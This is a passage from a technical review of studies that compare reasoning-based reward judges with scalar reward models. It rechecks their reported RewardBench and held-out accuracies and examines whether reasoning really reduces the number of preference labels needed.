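The figure of 40 appears to be 200,000 divided by 5,000, and it applies only to the strongest critic. The baseline never matched that model, so 40 is a lower bound for this test. Each pair has two critiques, one for each response, so the ratio is 40 ordinary pairs for each pair with critiques, or 20 for each critique. The figures of 62,000 and 90,000 are approximate because they lie between sizes that the researchers trained on.

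GPT-4-Turbo also critiques each test response before the reward model scores it. If the critique points out a bug in code, the reward model only has to count the bug against the response. This help could explain the advantage even if the model learned nothing extra about the annotators' preferences from the critiques in training. Ye and colleagues gave each model critiques in both training and testing or in neither, so the study doesn't show how a model trained with critiques performs without them.

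The baseline was also unusually weak at 5,000 pairs. On Chat, normally the easiest part of RewardBench, it was right only 25% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model that had merely learned too little should score close to 50%, so this one had learned to favor the wrong responses. It scored 69% on Chat Hard, where the rejected responses have superficial appeal. One possible explanation is that it learned from the small training set to penalize long or polished answers. In the paper, accuracy on Chat rises to 91% with more pairs, while accuracy on Chat Hard falls. The ratio of 40 comes from an average over categories that move in opposite directions, so it may not hold for any one of them.

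### Critiques helped less when the model already knew more

The starting model made a large difference. The table below gives the plain average of the four RewardBench category scores after training on 5,000 pairs. Command R is the same 35-billion-parameter base model after training to follow requests (instruction tuning) and further training on preferences.

| Starting model | Without critiques | With GPT-4-Turbo critiques | Difference |
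|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | 49.7% | 58.0% | +8.3 |
| Command 35B base | 56.5% | 68.0% | +11.5 |
| Command R 35B | 69.5% | 70.4% | +0.9 |

The paper's text reports larger gains of 16 and 14 points for the two base models, but those numbers do not follow from the category scores in its table.

For Command R, even the small gain depends on one category of RewardBench, Chat Hard. The researchers tried six critics on the four parts of RewardBench and on PandaLM, a separate set of human preferences. Critiques lowered accuracy in 26 of the 30 results, and the four improvements were all in Chat Hard. Critiques from GPT-4-Turbo reduced accuracy on PandaLM from 63% to 51%.

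Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R gained so little because it had already trained on a large amount of preference data. If so, critiques and preference data can partly substitute for each other. The Command R model without critiques also scored slightly higher than the base model with GPT-4-Turbo critiques. The newer judges discussed below all start from instruction-tuned models, so the Command R result is more relevant to them.

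### 707 examples, and then 9,125 more

Some newer studies highlight very small training sets that cover only part of the training procedure. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first train a judge on 707 preference pairs with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

The researchers selected their pairs from 10,000 in a carefully checked public dataset. Judge models tried every pair three times, and the researchers kept the 1,496 that the judges got wrong at least once. Removing near-duplicate prompts left 870, and a check for accuracy left 707. The researchers needed labels for all 10,000 pairs to know which ones the judges got wrong.

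The judge then trained further on HelpSteer2-Preference, another public dataset, mainly through reinforcement learning. The paper reports 9,832 training samples in total. If that includes the first 707, the second stage added 9,125. Counting the pairs used for selection as well, the procedure relied on about 19,000 labels.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, produced about half of the improvement for one smaller model, Llama-3-8B, and two thirds for another, Qwen2.5-7B. On RewardBench, Llama scored 68.8% before training, 76.5% after the 707 examples and 84.1% after reinforcement learning. Qwen scored 77.4%, 80.0% and 85.3%. Llama reached 80.8% when Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage, so training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces first added about three points.

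The judge in *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025, preprint) learned more from short explanations of the deciding factor than from full reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long chain of reasoning followed by a summary, and the team trained the judge on the summary alone. With the full text, Llama reached only 78.7% after reinforcement learning, lower than with no first stage at all. If a judge learned more from traces than from labels simply because traces contain more text, the full text should have worked better than the summary.

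The most dramatic comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter version of Think-J and CompassJudger-32B, a judge trained on about 2 million samples, more than 200 times as many. Think-J scored 90.5% on RewardBench, against 83.8% for CompassJudger. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Think-J started from, scored 86.5% without any of Think-J's 9,832 samples. It already beat CompassJudger, so we can learn very little from the comparison about how many labels a reasoning judge needs. CompassJudger also led on another test, Auto-J, with 80.7% against 75.8% for Think-J, so how efficiently a model appears to use data can depend on whether the test measures what it was trained on.

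### Think-J's rivals on the same data

Huang and colleagues also trained smaller models with several methods on the same preference data. They used HelpSteer2-Preference and HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, and added the 707 selected pairs to every training set. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
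|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge, no training | 68.8% | 68.8% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Answer-only judge, trained | 72.2% | 54.6% | 77.0% | 83.5% |
| Reasoning judge, imitation only | 72.2% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 79.7% | 83.9% | 79.0% | 77.3% |
| Think-J | 81.1% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 85.3% |

Think-J comes first in every column, but it leads the next-best method by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. RewardBench has about 3,000 prompts, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. The Think-J figures are also the better of two training runs with different methods, which gives Think-J a small advantage.

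Think-J's largest lead over the trained answer-only judge, 29.5 points, is mostly due to training on HelpSteer2 making the Llama answer-only judge worse than it was before. In the other three comparisons, the gap ranges from 1.8 to 8.9 points. A judge trained to imitate correct reasoning traces matched the answer-only judge once, beat it twice and did worse once.

So reasoning had a consistent advantage only when the judge learned through reinforcement learning or a related method that also uses bad traces as negative examples. Because the answer-only judges learned only by imitating the correct verdict, the table cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. It also covers only one size of each dataset, so it doesn't show whether the advantage shrinks as labels are added.

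The same experiment included a version of Ye and colleagues' method that used critiques from DeepSeek-R1. Adding critiques to the scalar reward model lowered its accuracy in three of the four columns and raised it by one point in the fourth. Both starting models were instruction-tuned, so this result is consistent with the earlier one for Command R.

### One writing sample, 17,200 training pairs

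Personalisation aims to learn the tastes of one person, who will rarely supply thousands of comparisons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, describe a reasoning judge that works from one or a few examples of a person's writing. It reads the examples and two new texts, discusses their tone and phrasing, and scores how closely each new text matches that person's style.

The judge needs a single example from a new author at test time, but to learn the general skill it first trained on about 17,200 constructed pairs from 63 other authors. No annotator compared the texts in these pairs. The better text was either something else by the same author or a copy of the example with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text came from another author or from a language model, which sometimes wrote off topic and sometimes tried to imitate the style. Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten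 times the size of the larger judge, helped build the pairs and wrote the reasoning traces. The researchers discarded traces that disagreed with the intended answer.

The 7-billion-parameter judge became more accurate with each stage of training. The first two columns cover new authors in familiar kinds of writing, and the last covers new authors in new kinds, such as blogs and chat logs.

| Training | News articles | Emails and essays | New kinds of writing |
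|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Imitation of traces only | 86.1% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7% | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| Both | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

Giving the trained judge three writing samples instead of one raised its accuracy by at most half a point. Nearly all of its improvement over the starting model came from the 17,200 training pairs.

Three scalar reward models scored between 63% and 69% on these tests. These were existing models built to judge general quality, and the researchers did not train them, or any answer-only judge, on the 17,200 pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges are far better at learning a style from one example. The scalar models' low scores show that models learn little about matching an author's style from general preference data.

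Much larger models did well without training on the constructed pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored about 94% on all three tests, and RM-R1, a reasoning judge trained on general preferences, scored between 88% and 90%. The tests are also narrow for their size, because the 334 pairs in the first set come from five authors and the 439 in the second come from three.

### A large training set can be the weaker one

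Most of these comparisons treat every labelled example as equally informative, so that 100,000 examples contain 100 times as much information as 1,000. This assumption fails when some labels are wrong.

Suppose a model has to decide between two rules that disagree about a certain kind of pair. Each label on such a pair is a vote for one of them, and it favours the wrong rule with probability $\eta$. Count $+1$ for each vote for the right rule and $-1$ for each vote for the wrong one. After $n$ votes, the right rule's expected lead is $n(1-2\eta)$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4n\eta(1-\eta)}$. For the expected lead to be $k$ standard deviations above zero, the model needs

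$$n = k^2\,\frac{4\eta(1-\eta)}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

The number of examples needed is about $0.56k^2$ when 10% of labels are wrong, $3k^2$ when 25% are wrong and $24k^2$ when 40% are wrong. The set with 40% wrong labels therefore needs about 43 times as many examples as the set with 10%. Comparing a reasoning judge trained on the cleaner set with an answer-only judge trained on the noisier one could give a data-equivalence ratio of about 40, even if reasoning contributed nothing.

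Error rates of this size are realistic for human preferences. Disagreement among annotators capped accuracy at 60 to 70% on some of the older test sets that Lambert and colleagues examined. In Ye and colleagues' training data, one person labelled each pair, and 87% of the preferred responses were only "slightly better". The small reasoning sets, by contrast, were all screened in some way. ThinkPRM's traces had to agree with the human labels, Think-J's pairs passed an accuracy check, and PersRM-R1's traces had to reach the intended answer.

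More data can help a model average out random errors, but not labels that consistently reward the wrong thing. If the annotators of a large dataset favoured long answers and the test rewards correct ones, more labels will only strengthen the model's preference for long answers. Older datasets can also have this problem. When weaker models wrote the responses, the worse one in a pair may contain an obvious mistake, so a judge can learn to spot obvious mistakes without learning to spot subtle ones. In such cases, the answer-only model may never reach the reasoning judge's accuracy, and the data-equivalence ratio has no upper limit.

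Two experiments show how much data quality matters when every model reasons. Khalifa and colleagues trained the smallest ThinkPRM on either 65,000 critiques that were right about every step or 128,000 that were checked only for the right verdict on the whole solution. The model trained on the larger set was substantially worse. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B separately on 1,000 pairs from each of two sources, with reasoning traces. It scored 68.3% after training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, which was slightly below its untrained score. It scored 75.4% after training on randomly chosen pairs from a curated dataset. If only one model in either comparison had reasoned, the difference could easily have been credited to reasoning.

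Reasoning may also make a judge less sensitive to bad labels. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by quality, using the gap between the scores that another reward model gave the two responses. They trained a scalar reward model and a Think-J judge on each group. When trained on the two higher-quality groups, the scalar model did about as well as Think-J or better. When trained on the two lower-quality groups, its accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases below 50%, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable.

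This is useful if a developer's labels are unreliable, but it complicates the claim about learning from few examples. A scalar model that falls below 50% has probably learned its labels well, and the labels were backwards. A judge that stays accurate despite them must be relying more on its earlier training, or on the 707 clean pairs if its training here included those too. The same resistance could be a disadvantage for someone with unusual preferences, since the judge might treat them as noise. When the labels were good, reasoning gave no clear advantage, so part of its apparent data efficiency may be tolerance of poor data.

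### Scalar models can catch up

If reasoning mainly makes up for scarce or poor preference data, scalar models should do very well when they have plenty of good data. Several results fit this prediction. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on 200,000 ordinary pairs without critiques matched one that also had critiques from Command R+. Command R's earlier preference training helped the 35-billion-parameter model about as much as critiques from GPT-4-Turbo did.

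Scalar models have also scored among the best on the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a scalar model from Nvidia, had one of the best RewardBench scores as of October 2024, according to Ye and colleagues. It averaged 94.1% across the four categories, compared with 90.5% for the largest Think-J, which has fewer than half as many parameters. A scalar model also came first in Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2.

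These leaderboard comparisons, like the ones that favour reasoning, are confounded by differences in model size, starting point and training data. But they do show that scalar models don't have to plateau well below reasoning judges. A developer with only 5,000 pairs and an untuned base model has some reason to expect written explanations to help. There is less reason to expect this with a good instruction-tuned model or a few hundred thousand clean pairs.

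## Does reasoning still win when both models train on the same pairs?

A few research groups have trained both kinds of judge from the same starting model on the same labelled pairs. This removes much of the confounding in the comparisons above, although the judges still differ in how they were trained and whether they had reasoning traces to imitate. Reasoning judges usually won on public benchmarks. They did less well on held-out pairs from their training source, and in one study most of them lost badly to scalar reward models.

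### RM-R1 with 8,700 pairs and with 72,000

RM-R1, the judge that Chen and colleagues built, first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a chat prompt, it writes a list of weighted criteria and compares the responses against them. On a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. For a reasoning prompt, which can involve mathematics, code or anything that needs specialist knowledge, it solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its own answer.

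The training set has about 72,000 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. In about 30% of the pairs from the largest source, the rejected response contained a formatting marker that the chosen one lacked, so a judge could have learned to look for the marker instead of judging quality. The researchers removed all of those pairs, then used about 8,700 of the remaining pairs for distillation (a set they call 9k) and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning.

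To measure what reasoning added, they also trained answer-only judges on the same data, from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9k pairs, answer-only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| 9k pairs, distilled reasoning | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| All pairs, answer-only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| All pairs, distillation and then answer-only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
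| All pairs, distillation and then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The paper reports averages of 76.6 and 79.2 for the two 9k judges, a gap of 2.6 points. But the three scores in each row average 76.8 and 79.1, a gap of 2.3.

Most of that gap comes from RMB. With 9k pairs, the reasoning judge leads by 5.1 points on RMB, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 0.2 on RewardBench, a difference far too small to mean anything. The RMB lead is too large to come from the choice of test items, because the benchmark has more than 25,000 of them. However, the researchers give one score for each model, with no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if they trained the same judges again.

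The RMB lead could also mean that answer-only training made the model somewhat worse. The answer-only judge's RMB score fell by a point when it trained on eight times as many pairs. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger and older model with no judge training, scored 72.3 on RMB, well above both answer-only judges. The comparison doesn't include an RMB score for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, so it's unclear whether reasoning raised the score or just kept it from falling.

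### An eightfold saving, and a gap that grows

The reasoning judge trained on 9,000 pairs beats the answer-only judge trained on all 72,000 by 1.7 points on average. This is the paper's strongest evidence that reasoning reduces the number of labeled pairs a judge needs. It implies that the answer-only judge needs at least eight times as many pairs to match the reasoning judge.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the extra pairs hardly helped the answer-only judge. Its average rose by only 0.6 points. When a learning curve is that flat, even a small lead translates into a huge number of labels. RewardBench is the only one of the three benchmarks where more pairs clearly helped, raising the answer-only judge from 88.8 to 90.9. There, the reasoning judge trained on 9k pairs scored 89.0, so it lost to the answer-only judge trained on everything. If accuracy rises steadily with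 the logarithm of the number of pairs, the answer-only judge would need about 1.2 times as many pairs to match it:

$$8.3^{\,(89.0-88.8)/(90.9-88.8)} \approx 1.2,$$

where 8.3 is the size of the full set divided by the size of the small one. On RMB, by contrast, no number of extra pairs seems likely to close the gap, so the ratio has no upper limit. A single ratio for the average of the three benchmarks hides this disagreement.

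The same table is also evidence against the claim that reasoning helps most when data are scarce. The average gap is 2.3 points with 9k pairs and 3.8 with the full dataset. It grows on every benchmark, from 0.2 to 0.5 on RewardBench, from 1.5 to 3.7 on RM-Bench, and from 5.1 to 7.1 on RMB.

But the reasoning judge with 9,000 pairs only imitated traces, while RM-R1 imitated traces and then went through reinforcement learning. The gap may have grown because of the reinforcement learning rather than the additional pairs. It would help to train one judge to imitate traces for all 72,000 pairs and another with both stages on only the 9,000 pairs. Without those two judges, the comparison can't show whether the advantage of reasoning shrinks or grows with data.

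### What happens when a distilled judge stops reasoning

One judge in the table was trained first to imitate reasoning traces and then to give its verdict without reasoning first. It averaged 77.8, only 0.4 points above the judge that never saw a trace. The gap should have been larger if imitating traces had lastingly improved the model's judgment of answers. On RMB, the distilled judge scored 72.0 when it reasoned, while this version scored 65.4.

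This suggests that the judge benefits more from writing its reasoning at test time than from training on the traces. Alternatively, tens of thousands of answer-only examples may have overwritten what the model learned from 8,700 traces. Testing the distilled judge without reasoning, before any further training, would distinguish between these explanations.

This judge is also the closest match for RM-R1, because both continued training from a distilled model. RM-R1 scored 3.4 points higher on average, leading by 0.2 on RewardBench, 2.4 on RM-Bench and 7.6 on RMB. But the two models still differed in two ways, because RM-R1 wrote reasoning and also learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

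On RewardBench, reasoning did no better than answer-only training unless the judge had first been trained to imitate reasoning traces. The untrained model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5 with a plain prompt, to 90.1 when the prompt asked for criteria, and to 90.8 when the judge also classified each prompt. The answer-only judge trained on all the pairs scored 90.9. The full RM-R1, which first learned to imitate traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, scored 91.4.

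Chen and colleagues compare RM-R1 with outside models, but they didn't retrain any of those models on the same pairs, so the comparisons don't belong in this analysis. They tested publicly available models where they could and copied the remaining scores from technical reports and leaderboards. They also didn't train a scalar reward model on their own pairs. The outside results do suggest that the 32-billion-parameter model is a favourable case for reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 that started from Qwen2.5 averaged 73.9, below the 77.5 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of similar size. Chen and colleagues found that larger models gained more from RM-R1's training method.

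### Think-RM and a scalar model on 6,000 pairs

Hong and colleagues provide the missing comparison with a scalar model, and they use fewer pairs. They started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took their data from HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 10,000 human-labeled pairs. They had QwQ-32B write ten reasoning traces for each pair and dropped any pair for which no trace reached the human verdict, which left about 6,000.

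All the judges then trained on those 6,000 pairs. Two reasoning judges learned to write short explanations, one from human annotators' text and the other from QwQ's. Think-RM learned from QwQ's much longer internal reasoning, using the longest trace that reached the correct verdict for each pair, and then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The HelpSteer2 test comes from the same source as the training data. HelpSteer3 is similar but more varied and harder.

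| Judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short explanations by people | 81.0 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Short explanations by QwQ | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Long traces, imitation only | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Long traces, then reinforcement learning (Think-RM) | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

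Think-RM beats the scalar model on all four tests, by 1.4 to 8.3 points. This is the best result for reasoning at a small scale in any of these studies. But the judge that learned short explanations from QwQ is level with the scalar model almost everywhere, so writing some reasoning before the verdict was not enough to beat it. Sampling 16 short explanations and taking a vote raised that judge's scores by at most about a point, even though the 16 together were several times longer than one Think-RM trace, so spending more computation on each verdict doesn't by itself explain Think-RM's lead.

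On HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the tests closest to the training labels, the judge that only imitated long traces did slightly worse than the scalar model. On RewardBench and RM-Bench it did about seven points better. In other words, the long traces made it better at judging in general without helping it predict the HelpSteer annotators' choices. The RM-Bench results by subject support this reading. Think-RM's lead over the scalar model was 12.8 points in mathematics, where a judge can redo the calculation, but only 5.3 in chat, 3.2 in safety and 0.8 in code.

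Human explanations had nearly the opposite effect. They raised accuracy on HelpSteer2 by 5.4 points over the scalar model, but made almost no difference on HelpSteer3 and slightly lowered the score on RM-Bench. This would make sense if annotators' explanations reveal what they care about, while another model's explanations mostly reveal how that model reasons. But the evidence is limited, because the HelpSteer2 percentages appear to come from a test of only 352 pairs. At that size, each score has a margin of error of about four points, and a 5.4-point lead is a difference of 19 pairs.

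Reinforcement learning improved the long-trace judge's HelpSteer2 score from 74.9% to 81.5%. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can help a reasoning judge learn more from the same 6,000 labels. But the researchers didn't train an answer-only judge, so Think-RM differs from the scalar model in both output format and reasoning.

Using the same pairs for every judge was also not quite neutral, because the filter kept only pairs that QwQ, a reasoning model, got right at least once in ten attempts. A developer with all 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs could train a scalar model on every one, including the roughly 4,000 that QwQ never got right. Some of those probably had bad labels, but others may have recorded preferences that differed from QwQ's.

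### The same experiment with 4,000 pairs

Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels that also record how strongly the annotator preferred one response, on a six-point scale. QwQ matched the exact label less often, so only about 4,000 pairs passed the filter.

With this set, Think-RM's lead over the scalar model was smaller on three of the four tests than it was with the 6,000 pairs. It fell from 6.0 to 1.7 points on HelpSteer2, from 8.3 to 5.9 on RewardBench and from 6.8 to 6.1 on RM-Bench, but rose from 1.4 to 2.7 on HelpSteer3. The judge that learned from human explanations scored 78.1% on HelpSteer2, higher than Think-RM's 76.7%.

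The two sets contain different pairs and different kinds of labels, so they are not two points on a learning curve, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. The results also do not support the expectation that reasoning's advantage grows as data become scarcer.

The researchers also used the judges to train chatbots on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares answers. The chatbot's win rate was 24.5% before this training, 27.5% after training against the scalar model, and between 31.6% and 31.9% after training against the reasoning judges. Judges with long and short reasoning were equally useful. The scalar model scored each answer separately, while the reasoning judges compared answers in pairs, so the training methods also differed. The four-point difference may therefore come as much from the comparisons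 as from the reasoning.

### One trace or thirty-two

In an earlier study, *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained all three kinds of learner from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a scalar reward model, an answer-only judge and several reasoning judges. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs about following general instructions.

The researchers trained the best reasoning judge on its own attempts at each pair, teaching it to prefer traces that reached the labelled verdict over traces that did not. This judge and the scalar and answer-only models all scored between 73% and 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge scored 78.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning matches other methods on familiar data and generalises better.

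Those scores come from a majority vote over 32 traces. Most of the advantage disappears in an appendix's results for one trace per pair. The reasoning judge's score falls to 79.2% on RewardBench, only 0.3 points above the answer-only judge, and to 72.1% on UltraFeedback, a point or two below the judges that don't reason. So the final judge did not learn these preferences better than the others did, and its lead on RewardBench came mostly from judging each pair 32 times.

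The researchers trained the reasoning judge on the data in three equal parts and tested it after each one. With one trace per pair, its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was 69.3% after about 20,000 pairs, 71.7% after 41,000 and 72.1% after all 61,000. The answer-only judge has no matching scores after the first two parts, so it is unknown how the gap between the judges changed as the data grew. But the reasoning judge never reached the answer-only judge's final accuracy, so these results give no evidence that it needed fewer labels.

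Another of their reasoning judges was trained only to imitate its own successful traces. Its UltraFeedback accuracy was about the same as before training, and fell slightly with each part of the data. The term "reasoning judge" therefore covers methods with very different results. Two judges started from the same model, trained on the same pairs and both reasoned before judging, yet they finished six points apart.

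Mahan and colleagues also trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs, the judges that don't reason scored about 94%, while the best reasoning judge scored 90.2% even with 32 votes. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the reasoning judge did better, with 87.2% against 70.8% for the answer-only judge, and the scalar model did worse than random guessing.

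This reversal comes partly from the answer-only judge getting worse. The untrained Llama model had already scored 76.6% on the same part of RewardBench when it reasoned before answering. It scored 78.0% on the other parts, where the best reasoning judge fell to 75.0% after training on UltraInteract and the judges that don't reason fell much further. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' answer-only Llama judge became worse than its untrained version after training on HelpSteer2. Reasoning may sometimes win because it protects abilities that narrow training would otherwise damage, which is valuable but different from learning more from each label.

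### When reasoning loses to a scalar model

Feng, He and colleagues (2025) report the results least favourable to reasoning in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*. They argue that earlier reasoning judges often do worse than a simple scalar model. They trained judges from four instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets: 20,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 14,407 pairs about following complex instructions, and 16,252 paired solutions to mathematics problems. They trained all the rival models on the same data, without traces from a teacher.

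The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four starting models. Each test uses held-out pairs for the same task.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Answer-only judge | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning judge, compares both responses | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning judge, rates each response | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
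| Reasoning judge with the new method | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The two reasoning judges in the middle of the table learned through ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They lost to the scalar model in all 24 comparisons. The answer-only judge also beat them easily on helpfulness and mathematics.

These scores probably don't reflect how well the models could reason about the pairs. Redoing a calculation should help most on mathematics, yet the reasoning judges scored close to chance there, probably because many of their outputs contained no usable verdict. Feng and colleagues say that formatting errors typically explain accuracies below 50%, and they raised all such scores to 50%. Eight of the 24 scores for these two judges are exactly 50.0%. The researchers also skipped the usual imitation stage, which would have taught the models to finish their reasoning and give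 a verdict.

Feng and colleagues checked whether this omission was to blame by testing the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had been through both stages. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics, and further training on the new data barely changed these figures. They conclude that the ordinary reward is the problem. But the same model scored 67.0% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and 86.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench in Chen and colleagues' tests, so its 55.0% on mathematics may mean that the new test did not suit it. Chen and colleagues let RM-R1 write up to 8,192 tokens, while Feng and colleagues limited their own method to 1,000. If they applied the same limit to RM-R1, it may often have reached the limit before finishing.

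### Reasoning with a scalar model's loss

The new method, which a later version of the paper calls Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization, keeps the written reasoning but trains it with a loss much like that of a scalar reward model. The judge writes a critique of one response. The researchers then ask it whether the response is good and record the probability it gives to "Yes". They do this for four critiques of each response and average the results. Writing $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ for the two averages, the predicted preference is

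$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\bar p_A}{\bar p_A + \bar p_B}.$$

If the annotator preferred A and the averages are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the judge gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.75. The training step for this pair has a weight of 0.25, the probability the judge gave to B. If both averages were 0.5, the weight would be 0.5, as in an ordinary scalar model.

Critiques also receive graded credit, whereas an ordinary binary reward would treat a narrow win and a clear one the same. If the four critiques of A led to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. For the rejected response, training instead favors the critiques that led to lower probabilities of "Yes".

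This judge beat the scalar model in all 12 combinations of starting model and dataset. Its average lead was 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on mathematics. Most of the individual leads are within the margin of error, because the tests have only between 784 and 1,000 pairs, but it is unlikely that all 12 would favour the same side by chance. (Some of the exact figures are uncertain. For one starting model, the paper gives mathematics scores of both 85.4% and 87.6%.)

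This comparison is the cleanest in one respect, because both models started from the same point, trained on the same pairs, and had no help from a teacher. It shows that reasoning can improve a judge even when the labels are its only source of new information. But the reasoning model's lead is much smaller than the leads in Think-RM's experiments with a teacher's traces, at least outside mathematics.

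The loss made a bigger difference than the reasoning. When the researchers removed the weight in the loss from the version based on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 61.4% to 58.5% on instruction following, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. The reasoning judge then no longer beat the scalar model on any of the three. Giving the scalar model critiques from the untrained Llama changed its accuracy by less than a point. Critiques helped only after the model had trained to write better ones.

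The two models differ in more than reasoning. The new judge's score is the probability of "Yes", while the scalar model's score comes from an added layer. The missing comparison is a judge trained with the same loss to answer the same yes-or-no question without first writing a critique. It would show how much of the new judge's lead comes from reasoning.

### Fewer pairs do not reliably mean a bigger lead

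The table below orders these comparisons by number of training pairs. Each figure is the reasoning judge's accuracy minus that of a comparison model trained on the same pairs, in percentage points. The figures for Feng and colleagues are averages over the four starting models.

| Reasoning judge | Starting model | Training pairs | Rival | Held-out pairs from the same source | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
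| Think-RM, labels with strength | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,000 | Scalar | +1.7 | +2.7 to +6.1 |
| Think-RM, two-way labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 6,000 | Scalar | +6.0 | +1.4 to +8.3 |
| RM-R1, distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B | 8,700 | Answer-only | not tested | +0.2 to +5.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, ordinary reward, compares both responses | Four models, 3B to 8B | 14,407 to 20,000 | Scalar | about −4 to −29 | not tested |
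| Feng and colleagues, new method | Four models, 3B to 8B | 14,407 to 20,000 | Scalar | +1.9 to +5.1 | not tested |
| Mahan and colleagues, one trace | Llama-3.1-8B | 61,000 | Answer-only | about −1 to −2 | +0.3 |
| RM-R1, both stages | Qwen2.5-32B | 72,000 | Answer-only | not tested | +0.5 to +7.1 |

The lead does not shrink steadily from top to bottom. The studies use different models, tests and training methods, so this isn't a learning curve, and those differences could hide a real trend. Only Chen and colleagues' study compares the two kinds of judge at two dataset sizes with the same starting model and kind of label. The gap grew in that study, but the training recipe also changed.

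The last two columns are more consistent, with the reasoning judge's largest lead coming on data unlike its training pairs in studies that also test held-out pairs from the same source. Accuracy on those held-out pairs measures more directly whether a judge has learned the preferences in the labels, and there the reasoning judge's results range from a six-point lead to a large deficit.

All of these comparisons train both models on the same examples, whereas *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* matched only the number of examples. But the smallest training set in the table has 4,000 pairs, which is a lot for a team that has to pay for its own labels. The table offers no direct evidence on whether reasoning wins with a few hundred pairs. ThinkPRM's results are closer to that size, with 500 and 1,000 solutions, but they concern checking mathematics, and the rival model may not have trained on the same examples.

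## Do the traces or the starting model bring in extra data?

Two judges can train on the same preference pairs and still receive different amounts of information. In RM-R1's smaller comparison, the answer-only judge learned from 8,700 labels, while the reasoning judge learned from the same labels plus 8,700 explanations written by much stronger models. The starting model can also bring in extra information, because it may have learned to reason from examples that aren't included in the count of pairs. Some judges also train on unlabelled pairs, which they label themselves.

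### What a teacher adds to a label

Suppose a judge writes its own traces and the developer keeps those that reach the labelled verdict. These traces depend only on the pairs, the labels, the starting model and chance. Write $\theta$ for the annotators' preferences, $X$ for the pairs, $L$ for the labels and $T$ for the traces. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Taking the starting model as given, $n$ pairs satisfy

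$$I(\theta; L, T \mid X) = I(\theta; L \mid X) \le n.$$

Writing longer traces does not raise this limit. A teacher's traces also depend on $K$, which stands for whatever the teacher learned about human preferences in its own training. The limit then becomes

$$I(\theta; L, T \mid X) \le I(\theta; L \mid X) + I(\theta; K \mid X, L).$$

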